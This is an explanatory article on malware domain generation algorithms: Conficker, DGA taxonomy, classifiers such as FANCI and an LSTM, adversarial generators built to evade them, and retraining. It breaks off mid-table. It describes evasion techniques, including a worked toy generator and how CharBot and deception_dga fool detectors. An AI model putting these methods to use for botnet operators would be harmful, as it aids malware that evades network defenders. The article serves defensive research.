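# The contest over malware's generated domain names as a precedent for machine-learning offence and defence

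## How malware uses generated domain names and how defenders detect them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is a routine in malware that computes a list of domain names from a starting value, the seed. The malware and its operator run the same routine on the same seed, so they get the same names without first exchanging a message. Defenders have fought these names by registering them, blocking them and, since 2016, training neural networks to recognise them. Researchers then built generators meant to evade these networks. The published record therefore covers machine learning on both sides of one narrow security problem, and is relevant to forecasts of how AI will fare against AI in cybersecurity.

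### Why malware needs a name to call

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, called IP addresses. When a person types a name such as example.org, the computer looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), a worldwide directory. It sends the query to a DNS server, usually one that its own network or internet provider runs. If the name exists, the server replies with the address. If nobody has registered the name, the server replies with an error code, NXDOMAIN, short for non-existent domain. Anyone can register an unused name by paying a fee to a registrar, a business that sells domain names. The registrar enters the name with the registry in charge of its ending (.com, .org, .de).

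Criminals who infect computers in bulk also depend on this machinery. An infected machine, or bot, is of little use without instructions, which the operator sends from a command-and-control server. Bots also connect to this server to fetch new code or hand over stolen data. Writing the server's address into the malware is easy, but anyone who gets a copy can read the address out of the program or watch where it connects. *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020), a paper on detecting generated names in real time, describes finding such a server as trivial. Once defenders block it, the operator loses every bot at once. Operators responded by spreading the risk over a few dozen fixed domains, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, but defenders learned to block those as well.

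### A generator step by step

Take a toy generator that makes five-letter names from the date. It turns 5 March into the seed 305 and then applies one formula over and over:

$$X_{n+1} = (21\,X_n + 7) \bmod 1000$$

This is a linear congruential generator, a cheap and old way of producing numbers that look random. Real malware uses the same device, as Plohmann (2015), in *DGArchive*, found when he took several families apart. The remainder of each number on division by 26 picks a letter, from a for 0 to z for 25. Starting at 305, the formula gives 412, 659, 846, 773 and 240, with remainders 22, 9, 14, 19 and 6, which spell wjotg. The next five numbers spell vgxoz and the five after that axapm. On 6 March the seed is 306 and the list opens with rwdud instead. (A real generator works with a far larger modulus than 1,000, so that its lists do not soon repeat.)

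Suppose the malware takes the first hundred names each day and adds .com. The operator runs the same calculation a week ahead, registers the sixtieth name for 5 March and points it at the control server. On 5 March, every bot tries the names in order. The first 59 lookups fail, and the sixtieth returns the server's address, which the bot then contacts. If defenders seize that name in the evening, every bot can already compute the list for 6 March, and the operator registers one name from that list.

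The defender's position is much worse, because covering 99 of the hundred names achieves very little when the operator can check which one is still free. The operator pays for a single registration, and only on days when it has something to tell the bots, while the defender has to deal with the whole list every day. This is a cost asymmetry, a lasting difference between what one side pays for a move and what the other pays to undo it. Plohmann lists it among the reasons for using a DGA, along with the extra work for analysts, who have to understand the program's code because they can no longer read the names out of it.

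Besides the date, the seed can be a constant or an exchange rate, as Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez note in *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense*. Any value works as long as the bots and their operator can both get it.

### Conficker

Plohmann traces a partial version of the idea to February 2006, in a malware family called Sality, but Conficker made it famous. Conficker was a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. It began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier, and it reached millions of computers. In its early versions, each infected machine computed 250 domain names a day. Variant A spread them over five top-level domains (endings such as .com) and variant B over eight.

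*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, describes how defenders responded. The security firm Support Intelligence began registering 500 generated names a day at its own expense (two variants with 250 names each would account for the number) and pointed them at machines that researchers controlled. This technique, called sinkholing, keeps the bots away from their operator and lets researchers count them. Registering the names at commercial prices cost thousands of dollars a day with no foreseeable end, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009). On 3 February 2009 ICANN, law enforcement, researchers and several registries met in Atlanta, and the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz took over, planning to block the names before anyone could buy them.

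Seventeen days later Microsoft received reports of a new variant, Conficker C. From 1 April, it would draw on a pool of 50,000 names a day, two hundred times as many as before, across 110 top-level domains (The Rendon Group counts over 116). The malware's author had only to revise one routine, but the defenders had less than three weeks to bring in registries from over 100 countries, and some registries would block nothing without a court order. Piscitello judged that blocking registrations "does not scale" as a countermeasure.

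The defenders nevertheless managed to scale up their blocking. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes the routine as it stood that November. Every month the working group sent 110 registry operators a list of the names due over the next several months, and automated checks confirmed that each name had been blocked before its date. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed said that the effort had kept the worm's author from regaining control of the botnet. However, the interviewees were 15 members of the working group judging their own work, and the names were by then no longer the only channel. Nearly a million machines had moved up to variant C despite the blocking, and C let bots pass files directly to one another. Millions of machines also stayed infected. Conficker does show that a determined coalition could match a two-hundredfold increase in generated names,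 but doing so took a standing international organisation and countered only one worm.

### Four ways to make a name

Conficker's names were strings of random letters, but other families build theirs differently. In *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (2016), Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues reimplemented the generators of 43 malware families and variants and drew up the taxonomy the field still uses. The example names come from Plohmann's slides.

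| Type | How it makes a name | Family | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Computes numbers and turns each into a character | DirCrypt | vlbqryjd.com |
| Hash | Puts the seed through a cryptographic hash function and uses the hexadecimal output as the name | Bamital | b83ed4877eec1997fcc39b7ae590007a.info |
| Dictionary | Joins words from a list inside the malware | Matsnu | termacceptyear.com |
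| Permutation | Rearranges the characters of an existing name | VolatileCedar | dotnetexplorer.info |

A person can tell at a glance that the DirCrypt and Bamital names are generated, but the Matsnu name could belong to a consultancy. The VolatileCedar name looks ordinary until it appears beside others from the same malware, as when *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) lists getadobeflashplayer.net next to egtadobeflashplayer.net.

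### Computing the names in advance

A sample of the malware contains its domain generator in compiled form. Reverse engineers recover the algorithm and the seed from the machine code, write their own version and run it for future dates. Defenders then know the names before the operator registers any, and can block them, sinkhole them or look them up when they appear in a network's traffic. The working group produced its monthly lists this way.

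Plohmann turned it into a public service, DGArchive, which at the end of 2015 covered 43 families and variants with about 280 seeds. Excluding Conficker, the archive's families generated about 18 million different names, and Plohmann found only one, wttttf.net, that two families shared. A match therefore lets a defender identify the malware family as well as detect the infection.

The method takes skilled labour for every new family, and it fails when analysts cannot get the seed. MITRE ATT&CK's *Dynamic Resolution*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the work as time- and resource-intensive and adds that more and more malware uses a seed unique to each copy. Gen Digital's *When Malware Authors Study Algebra* (2026) recounts that Bedep, a family active mainly in 2014 and 2015, took its seed from the European Central Bank's exchange rates. Even an analyst who fully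 understood Bedep's code could not know the next month's names.

### Watching lookups fail

In the toy example, the bot leaves a trace of 59 failed lookups on its own network. People mistype names, but rarely dozens of times in a row. *Detecting and Tracking the Rise of DGA-Based Malware* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes Pleiades, a system built on this observation. Pleiades monitors the failed lookups that pass through the DNS servers of large networks, finds groups of names that look like the output of one generator, and identifies the machines that looked them up. This works without a sample of the malware, but the defender needs a view of the whole network's traffic and has to wait for failures to accumulate, and a bot may find its server in the meantime.

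### Judging a name by its characters

A name-only classifier is quicker. It takes one domain name, without any record of who asked for it or what else they asked for, and returns a score, commonly between 0 for harmless and 1 for generated. The defender chooses a threshold, and the system flags every name that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of malicious names that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign names that it flags by mistake:

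$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

TP and FN are the numbers of malicious names that the system catches and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of benign names that it flags and lets through. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A detection rate alone therefore cannot show whether a system is useful, since a system that flags every name scores 100%.

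FANCI, the system of Schüppen and colleagues, applies this idea to names from failed lookups. It reduces each name to 21 features chosen by people. Twelve concern structure (such as length and number of parts), seven concern language (such as the share of vowels, the share of digits and runs of consonants) and two are statistical, including entropy, which is higher when a name uses many different characters about equally often. Schüppen and colleagues compare a harmless name from their university, bnxd.rwth-aachen.de, with a malicious one, dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net. The malicious name is longer (34 characters against 19), has more digits (20% against none) and has higher entropy (4.05 against 3.64). But runs of consonants make up far more of the harmless name, so no single feature is enough. FANCI therefore gives all 21 to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree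 is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from labelled examples, and the forest assigns the label that most trees reach. On a mixture of names from 59 DGAs, it detected 99.76% of malicious names and wrongly flagged 0.25% of harmless ones. When one DGA at a time was left out of the training data, it still classified 98.07% of names correctly.

A false-positive rate of 0.25% is significant on a real network. In one month, the central DNS server at Aachen recorded 35.8 million different names in failed lookups. Nearly all were harmless, such as typing errors, names from misconfigured printers, and random strings that the Chrome browser uses to test its connection. A rate of 0.25% would produce nearly 90,000 false alarms. Lists of popular and locally common domains removed up to 90% of the false positives in the Aachen tests, which would leave around 9,000 a month to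 review. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez put the rate that operators can tolerate at below 0.1%.

Two years before FANCI, *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) described a detector that does not rely on features chosen by people, such as a name's vowels or digits. The detector is a small neural network that reads a name character by character. Its first layer, the embedding, turns each character into a list of 128 numbers, which training adjusts. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer then processes these lists in order, carrying a state from one character to the next. At each character, gates (multipliers between 0 and 1) control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new character to add and how much to pass on, so a letter near the start can still affect the output at the end. A last layer converts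 that output into a score from 0 to 1. The network learned to distinguish the million most popular domains on the Alexa list from about 750,000 generated names of 30 families. It took 20 milliseconds per name on a laptop.

The LSTM detected 90% of generated names at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, or 98% at 1 in 1,000 with a lower threshold. A simpler model based on pairs of adjacent letters also detected 90%, but with a false positive rate of 1 in 550. The LSTM missed every test name from Matsnu, a dictionary family, and detected only 32% of those from Suppobox, another dictionary family. When Woodbridge and colleagues withheld the ten smallest families from training, the LSTM detected on average 64% of a family's names, while a random forest with hand-made features detected 74%.

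These figures are historical and are a poor guide to how current detectors perform. They also somewhat overstate the LSTM's accuracy, since popular websites have short, memorable names and a network's everyday traffic is messier. In *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets* (2019), Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues noted that the Alexa list even contained some generated names. They tested both designs on the same data, with ordinary registered domains as the benign half, and the LSTM classified 98.7% of names correctly against 93.8% for FANCI's features. The comparison put FANCI at a slight disadvantage, because the names had no endings or subdomains and eight of its 21 features therefore had nothing to measure. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) introduced a detector built on a residual network, a different neural design, which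 did at least about as well as the best earlier detectors on real failed-lookup traffic.

Woodbridge and colleagues also argued that a neural network would be harder to evade than a detector built on hand-picked features. An attacker who knows that a detector counts vowels can add vowels to the domain names, but a network's criteria are spread across its many weights. The researchers expected the network to be very difficult to beat without the same training data.

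## What it costs to evade a learned detector

Anderson and Woodbridge, two of the researchers who expected the LSTM to be very hard to beat, helped build an adversarial generator against neural detectors in 2016. An adversarial generator is a DGA designed to produce names that a classifier accepts as benign. Other teams published adversarial generators in 2019. The usual measure of success is the evasion rate, the share of malicious names that a detector labels benign at a given threshold. Whether an attack is worth mounting also depends on the resources it requires.

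Attacks differ in how much knowledge of the detector they require. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate which change to a name will lower its score most. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez call this the white-box case, and *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) implements 32 such attacks. Black-box attacks, which don't need the weights, include the four generators discussed most often in this literature: DeepDGA, deception_dga, CharBot and MaskDGA.

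Someone has to design, program and test a generator meant to evade the detector. The generator uses computation whenever a bot produces a name, and also beforehand if it needs training. It adds to the size of the malware, which has to carry the whole generator. The more a generated name resembles a real one, the more likely it is that somebody already owns it, so the operator cannot register some of the names.

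### DeepDGA

*DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) used a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator writes domain names, and the detector learns to tell them from real ones.

Anderson and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a name into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the name from that list. This took about 14 hours on one graphics card, over 300 rounds of 256,000 names each from the Alexa million. The copies were poor (metapack came back as mdtkhrhk), but this did little harm, since the aim was new names with the letter patterns of real ones. They then cut the autoencoder in two. The half that rebuilds names became the generator, with a new first layer that turns 20 random numbers, fixed by the seed, into its input. The half that compresses names became the detector, with a new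 last layer that classifies names as real or generated. In each round of adversarial training, the detector's new layer learned to separate real names from generated ones, and then the generator's new layer learned to get names past it. A round took seven minutes, and after three rounds further training gained very little. The resulting names included firiaps, thellehm and statpottxy.

Anderson and colleagues tested whether these names would fool an independent detector, a random forest with hand-made features that they trained on names from DeepDGA and ten malware families. The forest detected 48% of DeepDGA's names, compared with 85% of those from Pykspa, the next hardest family to detect, and at least 96% from each of the other nine. The generator had trained only against a neural network, so this is a case of transfer, in which names made to fool one detector also fool another of a quite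 different design.

The 48% comes without a false positive rate, and none of the ten families builds its names from a dictionary, so the test leaves out the real malware that is hardest to detect from names alone. A forest that had to recognise only DeepDGA missed about one name in 14. Still, the attack worked without any knowledge of the forest. The hard part was developing it. Anderson and colleagues write that training such a network takes "substantial art", because the generator easily collapses into producing the same output over and over. They kept names from earlier rounds in the detector's training data to prevent this. Much of their interest was in making training examples for defenders, so they had little reason to keep the generator small or easy to rebuild.

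### deception_dga

Spooren and colleagues took a less demanding approach. FANCI's 21 features were public, so they wrote a generator, deception_dga, whose names imitate benign ones on those features. They needed the feature list, their own copy of the classifier and a sample of benign names (100,000 from the Alexa list). They tested each version of the generator against the classifier and used the result to revise it.

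The table shows each detector's accuracy against each version, which is the share of all names, benign and malicious, that it classified correctly. Half the names were benign, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | How it makes a name | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 to 18 letters, all equally likely | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 1 | Lengths distributed as in the Alexa names | 0.873 | 0.993 |
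| 2 | Share of vowels also matches | 0.715 | 0.949 |
| 3 | Each character as frequent as in the Alexa names | 0.722 | 0.929 |
| 4 | Each character depends on the one before it | 0.599 | 0.855 |

Version 4 chooses letters from a table of letter pairs in the Alexa names, so it nearly always puts a u after a q. But much of the drop in the random forest's accuracy came earlier, with version 2, which imitated only length and vowel share and cut accuracy by 27 percentage points. Version 3, which imitated letter frequencies, did not lower the forest's accuracy any further. Spooren and colleagues suggest that this is because letter frequencies reproduce the vowel share less exactly than version 2, which sets it directly.

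The LSTM uses none of FANCI's features, and nobody had designed deception_dga against it, but its accuracy also fell. It flagged 87.1% of the malicious names but also 16.0% of the benign ones, 160 times the false positive rate that operators can tolerate. Longer training and a layer twice the size never raised its accuracy above 86.5%. Spooren and colleagues concluded that the claim about needing the same training data was "not entirely correct". *On the use of DGAs in malware* (2019), the journal version of the study, reports even lower final accuracies of 57.3% for the forest and 78.9% for the LSTM.

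These accuracies already include retraining. For each version, both detectors trained on four fifths of the generator's names and classified the remaining fifth. For version 4, they trained on 80,000 of its names, with no names from other malware in the data. A defender can hardly hope for better conditions, yet the forest did only slightly better than guessing.

The attacker needed little code or computing power. The program has 535 lines of Python, including comments and the table of letter pairs, and needs no external libraries. It uses a linear congruential generator for its random numbers and produced over 6,000 names a second on one thread of an ordinary laptop-class processor. Spooren and colleagues believe that the letter statistics would never need updating.

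### CharBot

*CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) also does without the feature list. The algorithm stores 10,000 popular domain names of at least six characters. It picks one, replaces two of its characters with random letters, digits or hyphens, and adds one of 22 endings, so wikipedia might become wixipe4ia.net. The date seeds the random choices. This is typosquatting, or registering misspelt versions of famous names, except that the misspelling has to get past a machine and no human needs to read it.

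Peck and colleagues write the attacker's cost of turning a benign name $x$ into a malicious name $\tilde{x}$ as

$$c(x,\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} d_L(x,\tilde{x}) & \text{if nobody has registered } \tilde{x} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_L$ counts the single-character edits between the two names. Each edit makes a name look a little more random and so easier to detect. But a name that someone already owns is worthless to the operator, and a bot that contacts it reaches a stranger's server and may malfunction. With one edit, Peck and colleagues found, more names slip past the detectors but more of them already have owners. Two edits proved a good compromise. The supply is ample, since with $n$ stored names of average length $\ell$ and an alphabet of $m$ characters, two edits allow roughly

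$$n\binom{\ell}{2}(m-1)^2$$

names, or about 1.8 billion for $n = 10{,}000$, $\ell = 16$ and $m = 40$.

CharBot takes up 18 kilobytes and its list of names another 145. Peck and colleagues tested it, along with deception_dga and DeepDGA, on three detectors: a close relative of Woodbridge and colleagues' LSTM, a random forest called B-RF with 26 features, and FANCI. They trained each detector twice, once with the million names on the Alexa list as benign examples and once with a million names that had resolved reliably in real network traffic, only 537 of which were also on the Alexa list. CharBot builds its names from the Alexa list, so a detector trained on that list might be unusually easy to fool. The table gives evasion rates for detectors trained without names from any of the three generators. FANCI's threshold could not be set to give a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, so its rows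 use 1%.

| Detector | False positive rate | Benign training names | CharBot | deception_dga | DeepDGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.1% | Alexa | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| LSTM | 0.1% | Traffic | 85% | 83% | 94% |
| B-RF | 0.1% | Alexa | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| B-RF | 0.1% | Traffic | 81% | 58% | 97% |
| FANCI | 1% | Alexa | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| FANCI | 1% | Traffic | 79% | 53% | 95% |

All three generators evaded every detector more than half the time, and usually far more. The LSTM trained on Alexa names missed 96% of deception_dga's names, but only 3% of ordinary malware names at the same threshold. Liu (2021) later described deception_dga as weak against deep classifiers, which fits the LSTM that had trained on deception_dga's names but not the one trained on Alexa names.

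Taking the benign training names from real traffic helped the defender somewhat against CharBot and deception_dga, but it made DeepDGA harder to catch. DeepDGA became the hardest of the three for every detector trained this way. Length is a plausible reason, since DeepDGA's names in this test averaged over 20 characters, against 14 for the Alexa names, and names in real traffic are also long. Which generator evades best therefore depends partly on the defender's training data, which an attacker usually cannot find out.

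Peck and colleagues attribute the transfer to the names' statistics. Two typing errors barely change a name's letter pairs, length or entropy, so the altered names have roughly the same statistics as any large collection of benign names. A classifier that rejects them must therefore reject many benign names too. The argument is convincing for a classifier that uses only the name, though it implies that evasion is a matter of degree, as the lower figures for traffic-trained detectors show.

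### MaskDGA

Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (2019), in *MaskDGA*, started from the names that existing malware already generates and altered them with the help of a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the unknown detector. The surrogate reads a name as a grid $X$, with a row for each position and a column for each possible character. A 1 marks the character that is actually there. MaskDGA then computes

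$$S_{i,j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(F(X), Y^*)}{\partial X_{i,j}}$$

where $F$ is the surrogate, $Y^*$ the label "benign" and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a measure of how far the surrogate's answer is from that label. The entries estimate how much each possible substitution matters for getting the name classified as benign. MaskDGA finds the most influential character for each position and makes the substitution in the half of the positions where the influence is greatest. It leaves the other half alone, so the names stay long, distinct from each other and probably unregistered.

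Sidi and colleagues tested MaskDGA against four detectors, including the LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues. They also tried replacing half the characters at random, which makes theirs the cleanest test of whether learning helps an attacker. By their reading of the scores, the detectors missed 2.5% of names without any attack and 42.5% after MaskDGA. Averaging their published detection rates in the same way gives a miss rate of 22% after random substitution, so using gradients roughly doubled the effect.

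The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking. For one detector, Sidi and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged names that are malicious) of 0.68, a recall (the share of malicious names that are flagged) of 0.52 and an F1 score of 0.39. They define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but the harmonic mean of those two figures is 0.59. Most likely, they averaged each score over the benign and malicious classes. If so, the detectors missed far more than 42.5% of the malicious names, perhaps as many as 85%.

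Two other features of the test made the attack look more effective. The surrogate was trained on different names from the detectors, but they came from the same dataset, with the same 20 malware families and the same benign source, so the attacker knew more about the training data than "black-box" suggests. MaskDGA also tended to insert underscores, because they occurred in the dataset's benign names and never in its malicious ones. Two of the five altered names that Sidi and colleagues print contain underscores. Registries do not sell such names, so the operator could not register any of them.

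### The Zaragoza benchmark

Each team had used its own data, detectors and measure of success. In 2026, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez ran the same test on all four generators in *The Simpler, the Stealthier*, a conference poster from the University of Zaragoza. They assembled three separate datasets, each with 100,000 benign names from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, and 100,000 malicious names from DGArchive, split equally among 58 families. They used one dataset to build the adversarial generators and another to train the detectors. The third supplied names for comparison, and its malicious names came only from four real families: Rovnix and Qakbot (arithmetic), Dyre (hash) and Suppobox (dictionary).

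The detectors were the LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short runs of characters that help identify generated names. Neither had been trained on names from the adversarial generators.

| Source of names | Labelled benign by CNN | Labelled benign by LSTM | Training time | Time per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (Tranco) | 96.0% | 97.1% | – | – |
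| Rovnix | 2.2% | 12.6% | – | – |
| Qakbot | 5.5% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Dyre | 0.0% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Suppobox | 64.4% | 93.8% | – | – |
| CharBot | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0.91 s | 0.00001 s |
| deception_dga | 84.1% | 89.6% | 1.52 s | 0.0001 s |
| MaskDGA | 1.9% | 7.9% | 9,409 s | 0.056 s |
| DeepDGA | 10.2% | 20.9% | 75,994 s | 0.11 s |

DeepDGA trained for 21 hours, over 80,000 times as long as CharBot, but evaded the detectors far less often than CharBot did. MaskDGA took 2.6 hours, and its names evaded detection no better than unaltered Rovnix or Qakbot names. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez conclude that resemblance to benign names is associated with evasion, but that computing effort does not guarantee it.

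Suppobox, which generates names such as tablethirteen.net without a trained model, evaded the LSTM more often than any of the four adversarial generators did, even though the LSTM's training data included names from that family.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The first row of the table shows that the detectors flagged 4.0% and 2.9% of benign names, though some of these may have been malicious, since Tranco contains malicious sites. At the volume that the Aachen server recorded, even the lower rate would mean about a million false alarms a month. A usable detector needs a much stricter threshold and would miss more generated names, so all the evasion rates in the table, including those for ordinary malware, are lower than they would be in practice.

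However, the threshold cannot explain DeepDGA's poor result. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Alexa-trained LSTM of Peck and colleagues missed 84.5% of CharBot's names, 87.3% of deception_dga's and 60.5% of DeepDGA's. The Zaragoza LSTM missed 84.8%, 89.6% and 20.9%, respectively. The two simple generators therefore evaded detection at almost the same rates in tests seven years apart, while DeepDGA's evasion rate fell by about two thirds.

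The benchmark apparently tested a broken copy of DeepDGA, perhaps one whose generator had collapsed or whose padding (the filler after the end of a short name) came out as digits. Its names had a mean length of 62 characters, close to the 63 that the domain name system allows between dots. On average, 89% of the characters were digits and only 5% were vowels, and a name used about seven different characters. The names in the sample that Anderson and colleagues printed in 2016 have 5 to 12 characters and no digits.

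Something similar may have happened to MaskDGA. Its names in the benchmark have the same mean length (21) and entropy (3.74) as Qakbot's, and nearly the same share of vowels and longest run of consonants. They contain hardly any digits, whereas four of the five altered names that Sidi and colleagues printed contain digits or underscores. Replacing half of every name to make it look benign should change these statistics more. Either the copy changed very little, or its changes did not make the names look more benign.

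These systems are evidently difficult to reimplement. Sidi and colleagues had the original DeepDGA code, but the generator still collapsed when they ran it with a newer software library and a different Alexa list. They got it working by giving the detector a head start in training, but the repaired version fooled their detectors less often than random substitution did. Peck and colleagues also had the original code, and their DeepDGA worked well. Only an eighth of the studies that Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez reviewed made code or data public, so most later researchers have to rebuild these systems from descriptions. The Zaragoza team has not yet made its planned comparison with the original papers' results.

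The benchmark is good evidence that the simple generators evade detection, because independent tests had the same result, but it is poor evidence that the neural generators fail to evade it.

### Training happens once

One objection to the benchmark's comparison of resources is that an operator trains a generator only once and can then use it for years on any number of machines. Even ten times the 21 hours of computing would be trivial over a botnet's lifetime. But every bot has to store the generator and use computing power to run it.

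Neither DeepDGA nor CharBot looks prohibitively slow. DeepDGA takes 0.11 seconds a name, or under two minutes for a thousand. CharBot generates a thousand in a hundredth of a second, but a bot that has all day to find its server gains little from the difference. Their sizes matter more. Peck and colleagues put DeepDGA's trained model at 6.5 megabytes or more, 40 times the size of CharBot with its whole list, and considered such networks generally too large or too slow for malware. But Sidi and colleagues thought MaskDGA practical even on point-of-sale terminals and small networked devices, though its surrogate model takes up 10 megabytes and the software to run it another 0.3. The surrogate's 160,853 parameters would fill only about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each, so a programmer could probably make the file much smaller.

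Names lost because someone already owns them matter even less, since they are too few for an operator who needs one free name a day to notice. Peck and colleagues looked up 500 names from each generator and found that one of DeepDGA's already had an owner, as did six of deception_dga's and none of CharBot's. Sidi and colleagues objected that DeepDGA's short, readable names are expensive or already taken, and pointed to laner.com from the original sample, which belongs to an electrical supplier.

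CharBot and DeepDGA do differ in development effort. Anyone who can write malware can write CharBot in an afternoon, whereas DeepDGA gave trouble to two groups of machine-learning researchers, including one that had the original code. The benchmark's training times are a poor guide to the effort an attacker would need, but its apparently broken DeepDGA is a realistic example of what that effort might produce.

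### Whether learning helped the attacker

A learned generator has the potential advantage of automation. Spooren and colleagues improved deception_dga by hand, version by version, and remark that a generative adversarial network could automate the contest between generator and detector. DeepDGA ran a round in seven minutes with nobody choosing features. If defenders changed their detectors often and in ways that people found hard to understand, an attacker might well prefer a generator that searched for weaknesses by itself.

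Evading the detectors of 2019 did not require that. Sidi and colleagues showed that choosing substitutions by gradient works better than choosing them at random, but they started from names that already looked random. CharBot starts from real names, so it can make its two substitutions at random. Neural generation did sometimes help. DeepDGA was the best of three generators at evading detectors trained on network traffic, at times by a wide margin (it evaded one random forest 97% of the time, against 58% for deception_dga). But in those cases the simple generators already evaded detection more than half the time, and an operator who registers one name a day can test candidates on a home-made classifier and pick one that passes.

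The attacker did need data about benign names. The table of letter pairs in deception_dga is a small statistical model that takes a second and a half to fit, and CharBot's list of popular websites is free to download. Because the defenders' networks had learned what ordinary names look like, an attacker could evade them by copying ordinary names, without learning anything about the networks.

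## What retraining costs and what it restores

Most detectors in these tests had not been trained on any names from the generator that evaded them. A defender who obtains such names can add them to the training data and retrain the detector, which takes hours or days of computing. In published experiments, retraining has restored anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the lost detection.

### From a new generator to a new model

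A defender has to do five things:

1. notice that some malware uses a generator whose names the detector misses
2. obtain names from that generator, labelled as malicious
3. retrain the detector
4. check how many benign names the new model flags
5. distribute the model to the networks it protects

Noticing is slow because a missed name raises no alarm. Somebody has to find the infection by other means, such as odd behaviour on a machine or a burst of failed lookups, and then obtain the malware. Labelling is slow because analysts have to reverse-engineer it. Once they have a working copy of the generator, they can produce names quickly; deception_dga would produce a training set of 100,000 in 17 seconds. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) lists both slow steps among the practical obstacles to retraining, along with the need for a stable model to start from.

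Training their own detector from scratch took about three days on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The detector combines two networks, one that reads single characters and one that reads fragments of words. Pre-training took about 29 hours for the first and 24 for the second, and teaching the pair to separate benign names from generated ones took another 22. An update can take far less time, since Sidi and colleagues retrained their detectors with only two more passes over the training data.

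The check on false positives needs benign names from real networks. *Hardening Inline DGA Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* (Sivaguru, 2019) reports that classifiers trained with Alexa names as their benign examples raised more false alarms on real DNS traffic. Benign names also differ between networks. For example, a university's misconfigured printers may look up names that occur nowhere else.

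A security company can do the analysis, the retraining and most of the checking once, no matter how many customers receive the model. Only the local part of the false-positive check has to be repeated for each network.

Researchers who test retraining rarely mention that a defender who has recovered both the generator and its seed can block future names without a classifier. Retraining on those names therefore helps only where the seed is unknown or the operator changes it. Operators change seeds often. Sidi and colleagues counted at least 150 new seeds in 2017 and 2018, more than twice the number of documented DGAs. New seeds do not always require retraining, though. Sivaguru found that classifiers performed better on new seeds in families whose names depend on the date than in other families.

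### What a new generator costs the operator

To use a new generator in future infections, the operator must program it and build a new version of the malware. Machines already infected need an update, which the operator can deliver only through a channel that still works. If a detector blocks the old generator's names on some network, the bots there cannot fetch the new generator. Bots that are switched off during the changeover restart with the old one, so the operator must keep registering names from both lists or give up those machines.

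Conficker's author managed such a change in 2009, but only for part of the botnet. A new malware family has no infected machines to update, so its author can choose CharBot from the first day. The defender then has to start by noticing the new generator, which is slow work. Researchers who test retraining skip this step because they already have the generator, so their results describe the defender's position some time after the attack has begun.

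### Where retraining worked

Sidi and colleagues took 100 names from each of 20 malware families, altered them with MaskDGA and added these 2,000 names to a training set of 264,456. Averaged over their four detectors, the F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.88 against MaskDGA and fell from 0.98 to 0.94 on unaltered malware names. The definition of these F1 scores is doubtful, so the recovery is more certain than its size. Part of the gain may have come from MaskDGA's underscores, which the detectors had treated as a sign of a benign name. Training on 2,000 malicious names full of underscores would correct that. The attacker also had no chance to train a new surrogate on the defender's new data.

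Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez report an even larger recovery for GADGA, a generator that Alaeiyan and colleagues published in 2020. GADGA creates names with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the candidates that score best on pronounceability and on tests of randomness. Retraining raised a random forest's accuracy against it from 0.47% to 98.15%. Both figures are probably the share of GADGA's names that the forest detected. The first can hardly be accuracy on a balanced mixture of benign and malicious names, because swapping the labels of a detector that scored 0.47% on such a mixture would make it more than 99% accurate. Without a false positive rate, the 98.15% shows only that GADGA's names had something in common that a forest could learn.

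DeepDGA fared badly against a retrained neural network too, as the next experiment shows.

### CharBot and deception_dga after retraining

Peck and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they fixed the false positive rate. They added 100,000 names from one adversarial generator to the training data, retrained each detector and tested it on other names from the same generator (made with a new seed for CharBot and DeepDGA). The table shows the share of names detected before and after retraining, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

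| Detector | Benign training names | CharBot | deception_dga | DeepDGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Alexa | 5.6% → 55.2% | 4.0% → 40.3% | 34.0% → 98.4% |
| LSTM | Traffic | 15.3% → 52.7% | 16.6% → 37.7% | 6.2% → 94.5% |
| B-RF | Alexa | 1.7% → 1.8% | 1.4% → 1.3% | 6.6% → 46.6% |
| B-RF | Traffic | 18.8% → 43.5% | 41.7% → 47.9% | 3.0% → 33.1% |

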